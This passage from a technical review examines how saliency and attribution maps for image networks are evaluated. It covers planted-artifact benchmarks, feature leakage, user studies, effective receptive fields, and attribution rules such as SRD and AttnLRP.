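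The comparison of the methods therefore rests largely on localization, meaning whether a map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. The rankings of the methods on different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35. Grad-CAM hit the box in 98% of images on ResNet-50 and 93% on a standard vision transformer. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, a form that takes less computation, it hit the box in only 55%, less than the 61% for a random point. SmoothGrad had the best average rank, but its hit rate still ranged from 70% to 97%. Like any comparison with boxes, these figures are evidence about plausibility, but they show that a method's record on ResNet-50 is a poor guide to its maps on a newer architecture.

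In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 14 earlier methods and ten networks, and added their own version of LRP for modern transformers. They conclude that no earlier method is reliable on all transformer families and that faithfulness correlation is indistinguishable from noise. The two papers share several researchers and many identical scores, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

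Whether the conclusion about earlier methods holds depends on what "reliable" means. AttnLRP, an earlier version of LRP for standard transformers, hit the box in 78 to 98% of images on all eight transformers and hybrids. HiLRP had a higher average, but its results ranged from 70 to 98%. AttnLRP's weakness is that its scores no longer divide up the logit. On four of five newer networks they added up to zero, and on the fifth to about three times the logit. HiLRP's pixel scores came closer, adding up to between 13 and 77% of the logit.

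HiLRP's developers say faithfulness correlation failed because the networks hardly react when an important region is masked, but another of their experiments suggests otherwise. They estimated Shapley values by removing whole segments of an image in many orders, then compared the maps with these values. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation was 0.417 for HiLRP and 0.077 for Grad-CAM, a difference well beyond the margin of error. On the other two networks, the two methods were too close to separate. Removing whole segments can thus distinguish methods on a network where changing a few scattered pixels could not.

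### A benchmark for segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, so a map has to explain why the network gave a whole region its label. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, tested four attribution methods on three networks and two datasets. They covered the highest-scoring 20% of pixels inside the region with the mean color and measured how far the average probability of the label fell there. They did the same with high-scoring pixels outside the region to see how much the label depends on the surroundings.

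The method that computes its map by masking squares of a grid did best in the deletion test. In the insertion test, it came last on both datasets, and a version of Grad-CAM came first. On one dataset, the gain from restoring pixels was 0.281 for the Grad-CAM version and 0.097 for the masking method. Sakib and colleagues think the insertion test favors broad maps and advise against ranking methods by that test alone.

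They also tested their own method, which combines a gradient map with the masking map. In the deletion test, it beat the purely gradient-based methods in every run but lost to masking alone. This is unsurprising because a masking map already records what happens when parts of the image are removed, and the deletion test measures almost the same thing.

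## Networks whose correct explanation is known, and people who use the maps

Nobody knows exactly which pixels a network trained on ordinary photographs uses, so removal tests can only estimate the answer. Researchers can also build networks for which they know the answer. They plant a feature, such as a watermark, in the training data so that a network can succeed only by using it. Then they confirm that the trained network relies on the feature and check whether the map marks it. Yona and Greenfeld's task with added rectangles and circles worked on the same principle.

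Planting a feature in the training images does not guarantee that a network will use it. If every junco photograph had a watermark and no chickadee photograph did, a network could tell the birds apart by either the watermark or their plumage. A map that marked the plumage might therefore be correct.

### Watermarks and other planted artifacts

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this problem by making the birds useless for the task. They keep each image's label with probability r and otherwise swap it for the other label. Without other clues, a classifier's expected accuracy cannot exceed the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5 the labels are random and the limit is 50%. They then add an artifact to every image that has one of the two new labels. A classifier that ignored the artifact would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴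 of getting at least 190 of 200 test images right, so a network that does this must be using the artifact.

The correct map is less obvious for images without the artifact. A network may answer "chickadee" because the corner where a watermark could be is empty. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the whole area R in which the artifact could appear as correct, for both labels. They measure the share of the absolute scores that falls inside it:

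Attr% = Σ |sᵢ| over pixels in R / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels.

Nothing outside R predicts the label, so a correct map should score close to 100%. A random map scores the share of the image that R covers.

The photographs came from Flickr, 1,200 per species, and covered pairs of bird species that classifiers often confuse, such as two kinds of tern. The five artifacts were a blurred periphery, a darkened center, a stripe with shifted colors, a stripe with random pixels, and a text watermark ("IMG" and four digits). Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 classifiers at r = 0.5, each with one artifact. They then used the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to compute maps for the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy.

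No method came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when R covered 40% of the image. The methods often marked a watermark better than the empty area where one could have been, so a map can mislead people about why a network gave the negative answer. Accuracy rises during training only because the network relies more on the artifact, but the only scores that clearly rose with accuracy were SHAP's for the watermark. SHAP also marked large watermark text better than small text. An engineer needs the opposite, because without a map people are most likely to overlook a faint artifact.

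When r is above 0.5, the bird also helps to predict the label, so the artifact should get only part of the credit. Zhou and colleagues divide the credit with Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. In a perfect classifier, the artifact raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1 if it is added first, and from at most r to 1 if it is added second. The bird adds at most r − 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. The artifact's share is therefore at least 1.5 − r, or 70% at r = 0.8. In another 120 networks, SHAP's scores for the watermark fell as r rose, as expected. The gradient's scores also stayed within the expected range when the watermark was present. Neither method did this for the other artifacts.

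Attr% can be low for a noisy map even when a person would notice the artifact. Suppose R covers 5% of the image, and its pixels score 10 on average while all others score 1. A viewer would see the watermark immediately, yet Attr% is only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or 34%. The weak response of Attr% to rising accuracy is stronger evidence against the maps, since a constant level of noise would not hide a growing reliance on the watermark.

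### A digit beside a meaningless pattern

A network can also be sensitive to places where the planted feature could have been but isn't. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) demonstrated this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* with a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, always contains the same pattern of lines. The order of the blocks is random.

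The trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy on new images. When Shah and colleagues blacked out the null block, the predictions stayed the same for almost every image. Yet the gradient maps of both a multilayer perceptron and a ResNet18 highlighted the null block as well as the digit. So did the maps from Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion. For some images, LRP marked only the null block of the ResNet18's input.

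Shah and colleagues call this "feature leakage", because the map of one image shows where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they trained networks on a version with the digit always on top. The maps then marked only the digit, except that LRP still marked both the digit and the null block for the ResNet18.

A simpler dataset shows how leakage can arise. Each input is ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which is also the label, and the other nine are 0. Adding up the first five numbers always gives the right label. The gradient of this sum is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the last five, no matter which number contains the signal. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can reach such a solution. If training converges, it leads to a classifier that separates the two labels by the widest margin, and one such classifier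 has a gradient that is equally large at every possible position of the signal. A network with 10,000 hidden units behaved as the theorem describes.

The gradient correctly measures sensitivity here. A 1 in any of the first five positions would change the sum, just as a digit drawn over the null block might change a BlockMNIST network's answer. But someone who reads the map as showing the evidence in this image will conclude that the lines in the null block matter. Multiplying the gradient by the input would solve the problem in the ten-number example, where the empty positions are 0, but not in BlockMNIST, where the null block contains lines.

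The result for occlusion is harder to explain, since covering the null block rarely changed the prediction. Covering part of the block may have changed the logit without changing the label. If so, the check by Shah and colleagues shows that the label depends on the digit, but it does not show that the logit depends only on the digit.

For networks trained adversarially, on images deliberately altered to mislead them, the maps marked only the digit, again except for LRP on the ResNet18. Shah and colleagues found the same contrast on photographs. They kept only the pixels with the highest gradients, or only those with the lowest, and trained new networks on each version. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels were more informative whenever less than about 40% of the image remained. For adversarially trained networks, the highest-ranked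 pixels were more informative. This test has the weaknesses of ROAR, but BlockMNIST, which doesn't require retraining, also supports the conclusion that how well a gradient map shows the evidence depends on the network's training as well as the attribution method.

### Birds with removable parts and newer benchmarks

Planted artifacts test whether a map finds a single feature. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests whether a map also ranks several features correctly. Its dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Because a computer draws the birds, it can draw the same bird again without its beak, and the drop in the network's logit then serves as the beak's true importance. To compare this with a map, Hesse and colleagues add up the map's scores within each part.

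The network's training set includes birds with missing parts, so an image of a bird without a beak resembles its training data, unlike the photographs with holes in a deletion test. Every species that has all the remaining parts counts as a correct label for such an image. Hesse and colleagues applied the benchmark to 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the true importances still rest on the assumption that the network processes each part separately. If the beak or the tail alone were enough to identify a species, removing either one would leave the logit unchanged, and both would count as unimportant. A good map that marked both would get a bad score.

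More recent benchmarks define correct scores in different ways. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs datasets with networks whose formulas are known, and derives the correct scores from the formula and a baseline. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines them by intervening on the input and measuring the effect on the prediction. Both give exact numbers, but neither settles what "use" means, since methods can give different scores even for a formula as simple as min(x₁, x₂). A benchmark will tend to favor methods that compute scores the way it does, whether by intervening on the input or by using the same baseline. Planted artifacts reduce this problem, since under any definition a map should not direct people to features that the network ignores.

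Researchers can misjudge which features a network must be using. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects onto backgrounds and concluded that some methods are more likely than others to highlight unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues argue that when the object and the background both predict the label, a network may rely on the background alone, so we can't assume that the object should get a high score.

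### Signals that the user does not suspect

Engineers often use saliency maps to find spurious signals, features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it. If they suspect a particular signal, they can add it to some images and see whether the predictions change, which is the kind of direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A map would therefore be most valuable for signals that nobody suspects.

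Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They gave all the training images of one class a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, from which the network estimates a child's stage of development, the tag marked the class "pre-puberty".

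To check that a network relied on the signal, they added the signal to images that the network did not assign to the planted class and counted how often its answer changed to that class. They called a network spurious if this happened in more than 85% of cases, and normal if it happened in less than 10% for every signal and class. This is more direct evidence of reliance than high accuracy, because it measures the signal's effect on the network's answers.

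They then compared the maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The maps should resemble it for the spurious networks but not for the normal ones. The table shows the average SSIM.

| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, spurious | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
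| Knees, spurious | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, spurious | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag whether or not the network used it. When the network did use it, Guided Backpropagation marked it most clearly. For the dogs, the normal network's gradient maps were even closer to the ideal map than the spurious network's were. A bright tag is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on the tag. SSIM may exaggerate how closely the maps match the ideal map, because the ideal map is almost entirely black and resembles any mostly dark map, but that would affect both kinds of network.

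The background blur was harder to find, with a similarity to the ideal map of only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets. But these figures are uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hands. Zhou and colleagues also found that success varied with the type of artifact, so it is plausible that the methods have more trouble with blur than with a tag.

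An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the maps of spurious and normal networks for untagged images. For Guided Backpropagation the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75, so the maps would give an engineer little reason for suspicion. For the other three methods it was only 0.32 to 0.42, but an engineer usually has no normal network to compare with and so would not know that anything had changed.

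A perfect attribution method could not solve this problem. If an X-ray has no tag, the network may well base its prediction on the bones, and a faithful map would then mark the bones. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) measure how strongly a training image influenced the prediction for a test image, then compute a gradient map of that influence over the training image's pixels. They report that these maps revealed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional maps did not. This could help find unsuspected signals, because a tag may be present in the training images even if the test image has none.

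*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader negative conclusion. It proposes another way to compare explanations of spurious and normal networks, and argues that some explanations may detect unknown signals. But even if a measurement can separate the two kinds of explanation, a person looking at a few maps may not see the difference.

### Whether people rely on the maps

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues tested the maps and the people who use them. They studied four faults: wrong training labels, accidentally reset weights, a misleading background, and images of a kind the network was not trained on.

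For the background fault, they placed all the birds in front of a sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use them. Most of the 15 attribution methods marked the background. But Zhou and colleagues point out that a network trained on these images can also classify them accurately from the animals alone, so a map that marks an animal is not necessarily wrong.

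The scores also depended heavily on the choice of ideal map. When the ideal map covered the background evenly, VarGrad had an SSIM of only 0.08, compared with 0.62 for the gradient. When Adebayo and colleagues weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the empty background, VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. The second version mainly measures whether a method marks the background the same way with and without the animal.

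For the fault with unfamiliar images, they gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. The maps often looked much like those of a network trained on clothing. For example, the digit network's gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70 with the clothing network's, although the rank correlation was almost zero. Someone inspecting such maps by eye could easily miss the fault.

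Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds, and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated whether they would recommend selling the network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Fault | What the maps revealed | How participants judged the network |
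|---|---|---|
| None | – | Median ratings of 3 to 4 |
| Misleading background | Most methods marked the background | Median ratings of 2 to 3, with a wide spread |
| Wrong training labels | Little visible change | Median ratings of 1 to 2, mostly because of the predictions |
| Reset weights | No change in the higher layers for several modified backward rules | Rejected, mostly because of the predictions |
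| Unfamiliar images | Often looked normal | Not recommended, because of wrong predictions |

The background fault is the most informative case, because the maps did reveal it. Most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet they did not clearly reject the network. For the other faults, they relied on the predicted breeds. This was sensible, since a wrong breed is obvious evidence of a bad classifier, and even a perfect map would have added little. Adebayo and colleagues note that people may behave differently in tasks where they can't judge the predictions themselves.

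Their 2022 study repeated the experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. A control group saw only predictions, and some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study tested a ranking of the most influential training images and TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example images. The table gives the median ratings.

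| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who saw TCAV scores and had received a warning rejected the spurious network. The SmoothGrad maps helped somewhat, since the spurious network's rating was one point lower with them than without any explanation. But the rating was still 3, meaning that the typical participant was undecided about a network that was unfit for sale.

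Adebayo and colleagues cite two other user studies with similarly modest results. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited help in predicting its output for new images. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found attribution maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

### Agreement with a radiologist's outline

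In medical imaging, researchers often ask whether a map marks the same place an expert would. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, for example, measured the overlap between maps and boxes around abnormalities. This overlap matters if the map is meant to direct a doctor's attention to the right part of a scan, but measuring it does not test what the network used.

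Suppose a network recognizes pneumonia by a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful map marks the corner and doesn't overlap with the radiologist's outline. A method that always marks the middle of the lungs, whatever the network does, may overlap with the outline well. The unfaithful map then gets the better score, and the hospital learns nothing about the tag. This worry is realistic, since Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which no outline of a fracture could reveal.

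A saliency map's overlap with an abnormality would be good evidence that the map is faithful if we already knew that the network relied on the abnormality. Deleting the abnormality from the scan, or adding it to a healthy one, could show this. High accuracy alone can't show it, because a network and a doctor can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, as Zhou and colleagues observe.

Overlap is still a common measure despite this problem. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (November 2026) compares 15 attribution methods on nine measures. Three of the measures score how well the highest-attribution pixels match a mask of the object. The others include faithfulness correlation and similar tests, so the comparison doesn't depend on overlap alone.

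### Are planted features too simple?

Most planted features are cruder than natural ones. A watermark has sharp edges and a limited area, while a junco's plumage looks different in every pose. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) similarly warns that current evaluations of explanations for debugging might not transfer to real-world conditions. This is a strong objection to relying on good results on planted features. For instance, SHAP's relatively good performance on watermarks is little reason to expect it to find a subtle texture in an X-ray.

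It is a weaker defense against bad results. If a method misses the only feature that a network can use, people need a reason to trust it on photographs where many features act together. One possible reason is that the failure came from a peculiarity of the test images. For example, the black background of MNIST digits made Integrated Gradients look worse in the randomization tests than it would have on most photographs. The leakage in BlockMNIST is harder to dismiss, because it arises from the digit's ability to appear in different places, which objects in natural photographs can also do.

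Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to plant more realistic features. They also recommend that developers test their chosen method before interpreting a real network, by training a second network that is guaranteed to use a known feature and checking that the method marks it. A hospital could do this by adding a faint tag to its own X-rays. The result would be more relevant to its scans than a published ranking, but would reveal little about how the method handles signals that nobody had thought to plant.

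## Computing which pixels drive one unit in one image

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns maps of a classifier's output. Researchers who study a network's internals also want to know which pixels of a photograph made a single unit respond. The theoretical receptive field is only a very coarse answer, because it doesn't distinguish between the pixels inside it, and in deep networks it is often larger than the whole photograph.

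### How influence spreads inside the receptive field

Pixels near the center of the receptive field have more influence because more paths connect them to the unit. For example, the input might be a single row of pixels, with every layer adding up three neighboring values, each with a weight of 1. After one layer, a unit has one path to each of three pixels. After two layers, the path counts are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and after three they are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. Since every weight is 1, the number of paths to a pixel equals the derivative of the unit with respect to that pixel.

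Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that this pattern approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, as the number of layers grows. For n layers of k × k filters with equal weights, its standard deviation in pixels is

√(n(k² − 1) / 12).

With 20 layers of 3 × 3 filters, the theoretical field is 1 + 20 × 2 = 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation of the influence is only √(20 × 8 / 12), or about 3.7 pixels. The central square of 15 × 15 pixels covers 13% of the field's area and accounts for about 92% of the influence. Along a single row, the center pixel has 377,379,369 paths to the unit and the outermost pixel has one.

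The field's width grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of layers. Going from 20 to 80 layers widens the field from 41 to 161 pixels but doubles the standard deviation to 7.3 pixels, so the standard deviation falls from 8.9% to 4.5% of the width.

Real networks have unequal weights, many of them negative. If the weights are random with mean zero, the average derivative is zero everywhere, but the variance of the derivative has the Gaussian shape. For networks with ReLUs, this result also assumes that the ReLUs' on/off states are independent of the weights. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, random ReLU networks still had nearly Gaussian fields. Training enlarged the fields. In a network that segments street scenes, the effective field grew from about 100 pixels in diameter to almost 150, compared with a theoretical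 field 505 pixels wide.

The square-root rule fits trained classifiers less well. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) measured the effective fields of pretrained ResNets on photographs of birds. The theoretical fields of ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 are 427, 971 and 1,451 pixels wide, but the standard deviations of their effective fields were all between 58 and 65 pixels, so greater depth did not enlarge the effective field. Luo and colleagues' main conclusion, that the effective field fills a small and shrinking part of the theoretical one, holds even more strongly in these networks.

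Kim and colleagues also found a checkerboard pattern inside the bell curve, with large differences in influence between adjacent pixels. This pattern appears when a filter with an odd width moves two pixels at a time, because some pixels then fall under more filter positions than their neighbors. A gradient map for a single unit can contain the same pattern, and a viewer could easily mistake it for detail in the photograph.

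### Why an average can't explain one response

Suppose a unit outputs the larger of two values, x₁ from the left of the image and x₂ from the right. In each image its gradient is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). If each side has the larger value in half of the images, the average gradient is (½, ½), which is not the gradient for any single image. The average shows that both sides can drive the unit, but not which side drove it in a particular image.

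Luo and colleagues took averages because they were studying architectures, and the derivative in a network with ReLUs depends on the image. Kim and colleagues describe the gradient map of a single image as sparse and dependent on that image, so they averaged over a large set of photographs. They also averaged over all the channels at the central position of the layer, so the resulting map doesn't distinguish a channel that responds to bills from one that responds to branches.

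Averaging the photographs instead of the gradients has a similar drawback. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, averaged the image patches that activated a neuron in a 34-layer ResNet. The average patch showed broad tendencies, but the neuron's detailed properties were hard to make out.

Average fields remain useful for comparing architectures. *Vision-TTT* (2026) uses them to compare its new network with several others. In three of the networks, including the vision transformer DeiT, the effective field covers the whole image, so the average field doesn't even narrow down which part of the image to examine.

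### Covering patches and enlarging activation maps

Occlusion can produce a separate map for each image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied two networks with the same architecture, one trained to recognize scenes and the other to recognize objects. For each unit, they selected the images, out of 200,000, that activated it most strongly. They made about 5,000 copies of each selected image and covered a different spot in each copy with a random patch of 11 × 11 pixels, moving the patch three pixels at a time. They mapped the change in the unit's activation at each spot and called the result a discrepancy map.

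This map shows which pixels drive the unit in one image. Zhou and colleagues then centered each unit's maps on the position where the unit was most active and averaged them to estimate the size of its receptive field. The table gives these estimates for the scene network, in pixels.

| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 19 | 17.8 |
| Second pooling layer | 67 | 37.4 |
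| Third convolutional layer | 99 | 52.1 |
| Fourth convolutional layer | 131 | 60.0 |
| Last pooling layer | 195 | 72.0 |

The measured field fills nearly all of the theoretical field in the first pooling layer but only 14% of its area in the last. This agrees with the later theory of Luo and colleagues, even though the measurement comes from covering patches of the image instead of taking derivatives.

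Occlusion measures a real change in the unit, and one run on a covered copy gives the change for every unit in the network. But it takes 5,000 runs per image, and the maps can't show details much finer than the patch. The random patch also adds edges and colors, which may excite some units. As in other removal tests, two features can both look unimportant if either is enough on its own.

Another approach takes much less computation because it uses only the locations where the unit is active. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) enlarged each channel's activation map to the size of the image and kept the positions above a threshold as a mask. It set each channel's threshold so that 0.5% of the channel's activations across the dataset exceeded it. In a layer with 13 × 13 positions, that is less than one position per image on average, so the mask is empty for many images and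 covers a larger area in a few. The paper then measured how well the masks overlapped with areas that people had labeled as, for example, "lamp" or "wheel".

The method takes one forward pass per image and no backpropagation. But the mask marks where the unit responded, and the pixels that caused the response may be elsewhere. Bau and colleagues align each activation with the center of its receptive field. This is a reasonable approximation in a convolutional network because most of the influence comes from near the center, although a unit in the fourth convolutional layer of the scene network could still be responding to something 60 pixels away. There is much less reason to expect the cause to be nearby in a transformer, because attention can bring in information from any patch.

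### An attribution map with a unit as its target

The instance-specific effective receptive field, or iERF, replaces the position of the response with an attribution to the pixels. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, define it for a feature k and an image I as

iERFₖ(I) = {(p, A(p | zₖ, I)) : p ∈ I}.

Here zₖ is the feature's activation, and A(p | zₖ, I) is the score that an attribution method gives to pixel or patch p. So an iERF is a saliency map whose target is an internal activation instead of a logit.

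The feature can also be a direction that a sparse autoencoder found. The feature's value is then a weighted sum of the channels at one position, plus a constant, passed through a ReLU. To map the feature, one works back from that value through the weighted sum to the channels, then through the network to the image.

The definition does not specify the attribution method, so a unit has a separate iERF for each method. If the unit computes min(x₁, x₂), Integrated Gradients and Shapley–Shubik give it different iERFs, just as they would give an output different attributions. Saturation, noise and the choice of baseline can also affect maps for units.

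The weight test works differently for a unit because randomizing the layers above it cannot change its activation, so a faithful iERF should not change either. Testing whether an iERF depends on what the network has learned requires randomizing the layers below the unit or the unit's own weights.

Han, Kim and Kwak have become more cautious about what these maps establish. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), they described the field as the patches that "causally drive" an activation. In their 2026 paper, they refer to "attributional evidence" and state that they do not claim formal causal identification. The new wording is more accurate, given Sarpong and Commey's warning against reading maps as causal claims.

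### Sharing ratio decomposition

For convolutional networks, the group computes iERFs with its own method, sharing ratio decomposition (SRD), described in *Respect the Model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024). SRD works with pointwise feature vectors (PFVs) instead of single channels. A PFV contains the activations of all channels at one position in a layer. The researchers chose vectors because a single channel often responds to several unrelated things, while the channels together may represent something more specific.

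The method builds the fields from the image upward:

1. Each input pixel's field is the pixel itself.
2. At each position of the next layer, take the vector v before its ReLU and split it into contributions v̂ᵢ, one from each vector in the layer below that feeds into it.
3. Calculate the sharing ratio μᵢ = (v̂ᵢ · v) / ‖v‖², the inner product of the contribution with the whole vector, divided by the squared length of the whole vector.
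4. Add up the fields of the lower vectors, each multiplied by its sharing ratio.
5. Repeat for every layer up to the one under study.

For example, let v = (3, 4) be the sum of (3, 0) from a lower vector A and (0, 4) from a lower vector B. The inner products of these contributions with v are 9 and 16, and the squared length of v is 25, so the ratios are 0.36 and 0.64. If A's field is split equally between pixels 1 and 2, and B's equally between pixels 2 and 3, then v's field has weights 0.18, 0.50 and 0.32 on pixels 1, 2 and 3. The ratios always add up to 1, because the contributions add up to v and v · v / ‖v‖² = 1.

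A ratio can be negative. If (3, 4) is instead the sum of (6, 4) and (−3, 0), the ratios are 34/25 = 1.36 and −9/25 = −0.36. The first contribution's field then gets a weight above 1 and the second's gets a negative weight. This is reasonable because the second contribution points partly against the final vector v.

The split in step 2 is simple for a convolution because it adds up weighted inputs. Han and colleagues divide the layer's bias among the lower vectors in proportion to their lengths. For max-pooling, they credit each channel to the position with the largest value.

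The inner product can miss contributions that change the vector's direction. For example, the vector (3, 4) is the sum of the contributions (7, 1) and (−4, 3). Dividing each contribution's inner product with (3, 4) by the squared length of (3, 4) gives 25/25 = 1 and 0/25 = 0, so the second contribution receives a score of zero. Yet without it the vector would be (7, 1), which points 45 degrees away from (3, 4). This is a serious weakness if the vector's direction represents what the network has detected.

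SRD also gives every channel at a position the same field. In the first example, a unit that reads only the first channel gets its whole activation of 3 from A. Its correct shares are therefore 1 for A and 0 for B, but SRD assigns it the vector's shares of 0.36 and 0.64. The field of a PFV shows what produced the overall state at that position, but a single channel or autoencoder feature there may depend on quite different pixels.

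### Credit for channels that are switched off

Han and colleagues calculate the ratios before the ReLU so that inactive channels count too. To support this, they recorded which ReLUs were active and which positions max-pooling selected for each ImageNet validation image. They then fed the network an all-zero image while keeping the same ReLUs active and the same positions selected. VGG-16 still labeled 57.5% of the images correctly, compared with 69.8% normally, and ResNet-50 labeled 56.9% correctly, compared with 74.4% normally. The pattern of active and inactive units evidently contains much of the information about the label.

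That is a good reason to consider inactive channels, but it doesn't justify how much credit SRD gives them. Suppose A contributes (3, 0) and B contributes (0, −4). The vector before the ReLU is (3, −4), and the ratios are again 0.36 and 0.64. After the ReLU, the vector is (3, 0). Removing B would leave that output unchanged, since the second channel would still be 0, but SRD passes B's field to the next layer with a weight of 64%. If B had contributed (0, −0.1) instead, the output would be the same, but B's share would be 0.1%.

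The experiment with all-zero images can't settle this, because it holds the entire pattern fixed and so doesn't measure how much the input to any one inactive channel matters.

### Why transformers need a different rule

SRD has to split a vector into contributions that each depend on one lower vector, but attention doesn't allow this. An attention layer scores how relevant each patch is to a given patch. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights, and the output is the weighted average of a "value" from each patch. Both the weights and the values depend on the image, so an attribution method has to divide the credit for their product between them.

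For vision transformers, Kim, Han and Kwak therefore use AttnLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues introduced in *AttnLRP* (2024). They report that it takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. It can start from internal activations as well as outputs. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on language models and vision transformers and found it more faithful than the alternatives.

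If a patch attends to two patches with values of 5 and 10 and attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its output is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 + 2 = 6. If the output has a relevance of 6, the two products get 4 and 2. AttnLRP then splits each product's relevance equally between the weight and the value, so the values get 2 and 1, as do the attention weights.

The relevance of the attention weights must then pass through the softmax. If zᵢ is a score before the softmax, Aᵢ the resulting weight and R(Aᵢ) the weight's relevance, the rule is

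R(zᵢ) = zᵢ × (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ Σⱼ R(Aⱼ)).

Scores of 1.39 and 0 produce the weights 0.8 and 0.2. The first score gets an attribution of 1.39 × (2 − 0.8 × 3), or about −0.55. This is negative because more attention to the first patch would pull the average down toward 5. The second score gets an attribution of 0 because the score itself is 0, even though raising it would increase the output.

The softmax rule shares this blind spot with gradient times input because it can be derived from that method. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the derivation and shows that AttnLRP can be run as a modified version of gradient times input. The total relevance also changes at this step, from 3 for the two weights to −0.55 for the two scores, so it no longer adds up to the activation.

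The equal split between factors causes another problem. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A computer can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two.

| Calculation | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

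The scores depend on the order of multiplication, even though the function is the same. Setting any of the three numbers to zero reduces the product from 24 to zero, so they get equal scores when scored by removal.

You et al. also compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older variant that treats the attention weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values. In BERT, CP-LRP agreed better with the effect of removing each input, although AttnLRP scores better on insertion and deletion tests. Treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers. These experiments used text, so they don't show which variant is better for images, but they are a reason to compare the two before relying on a unit's map.

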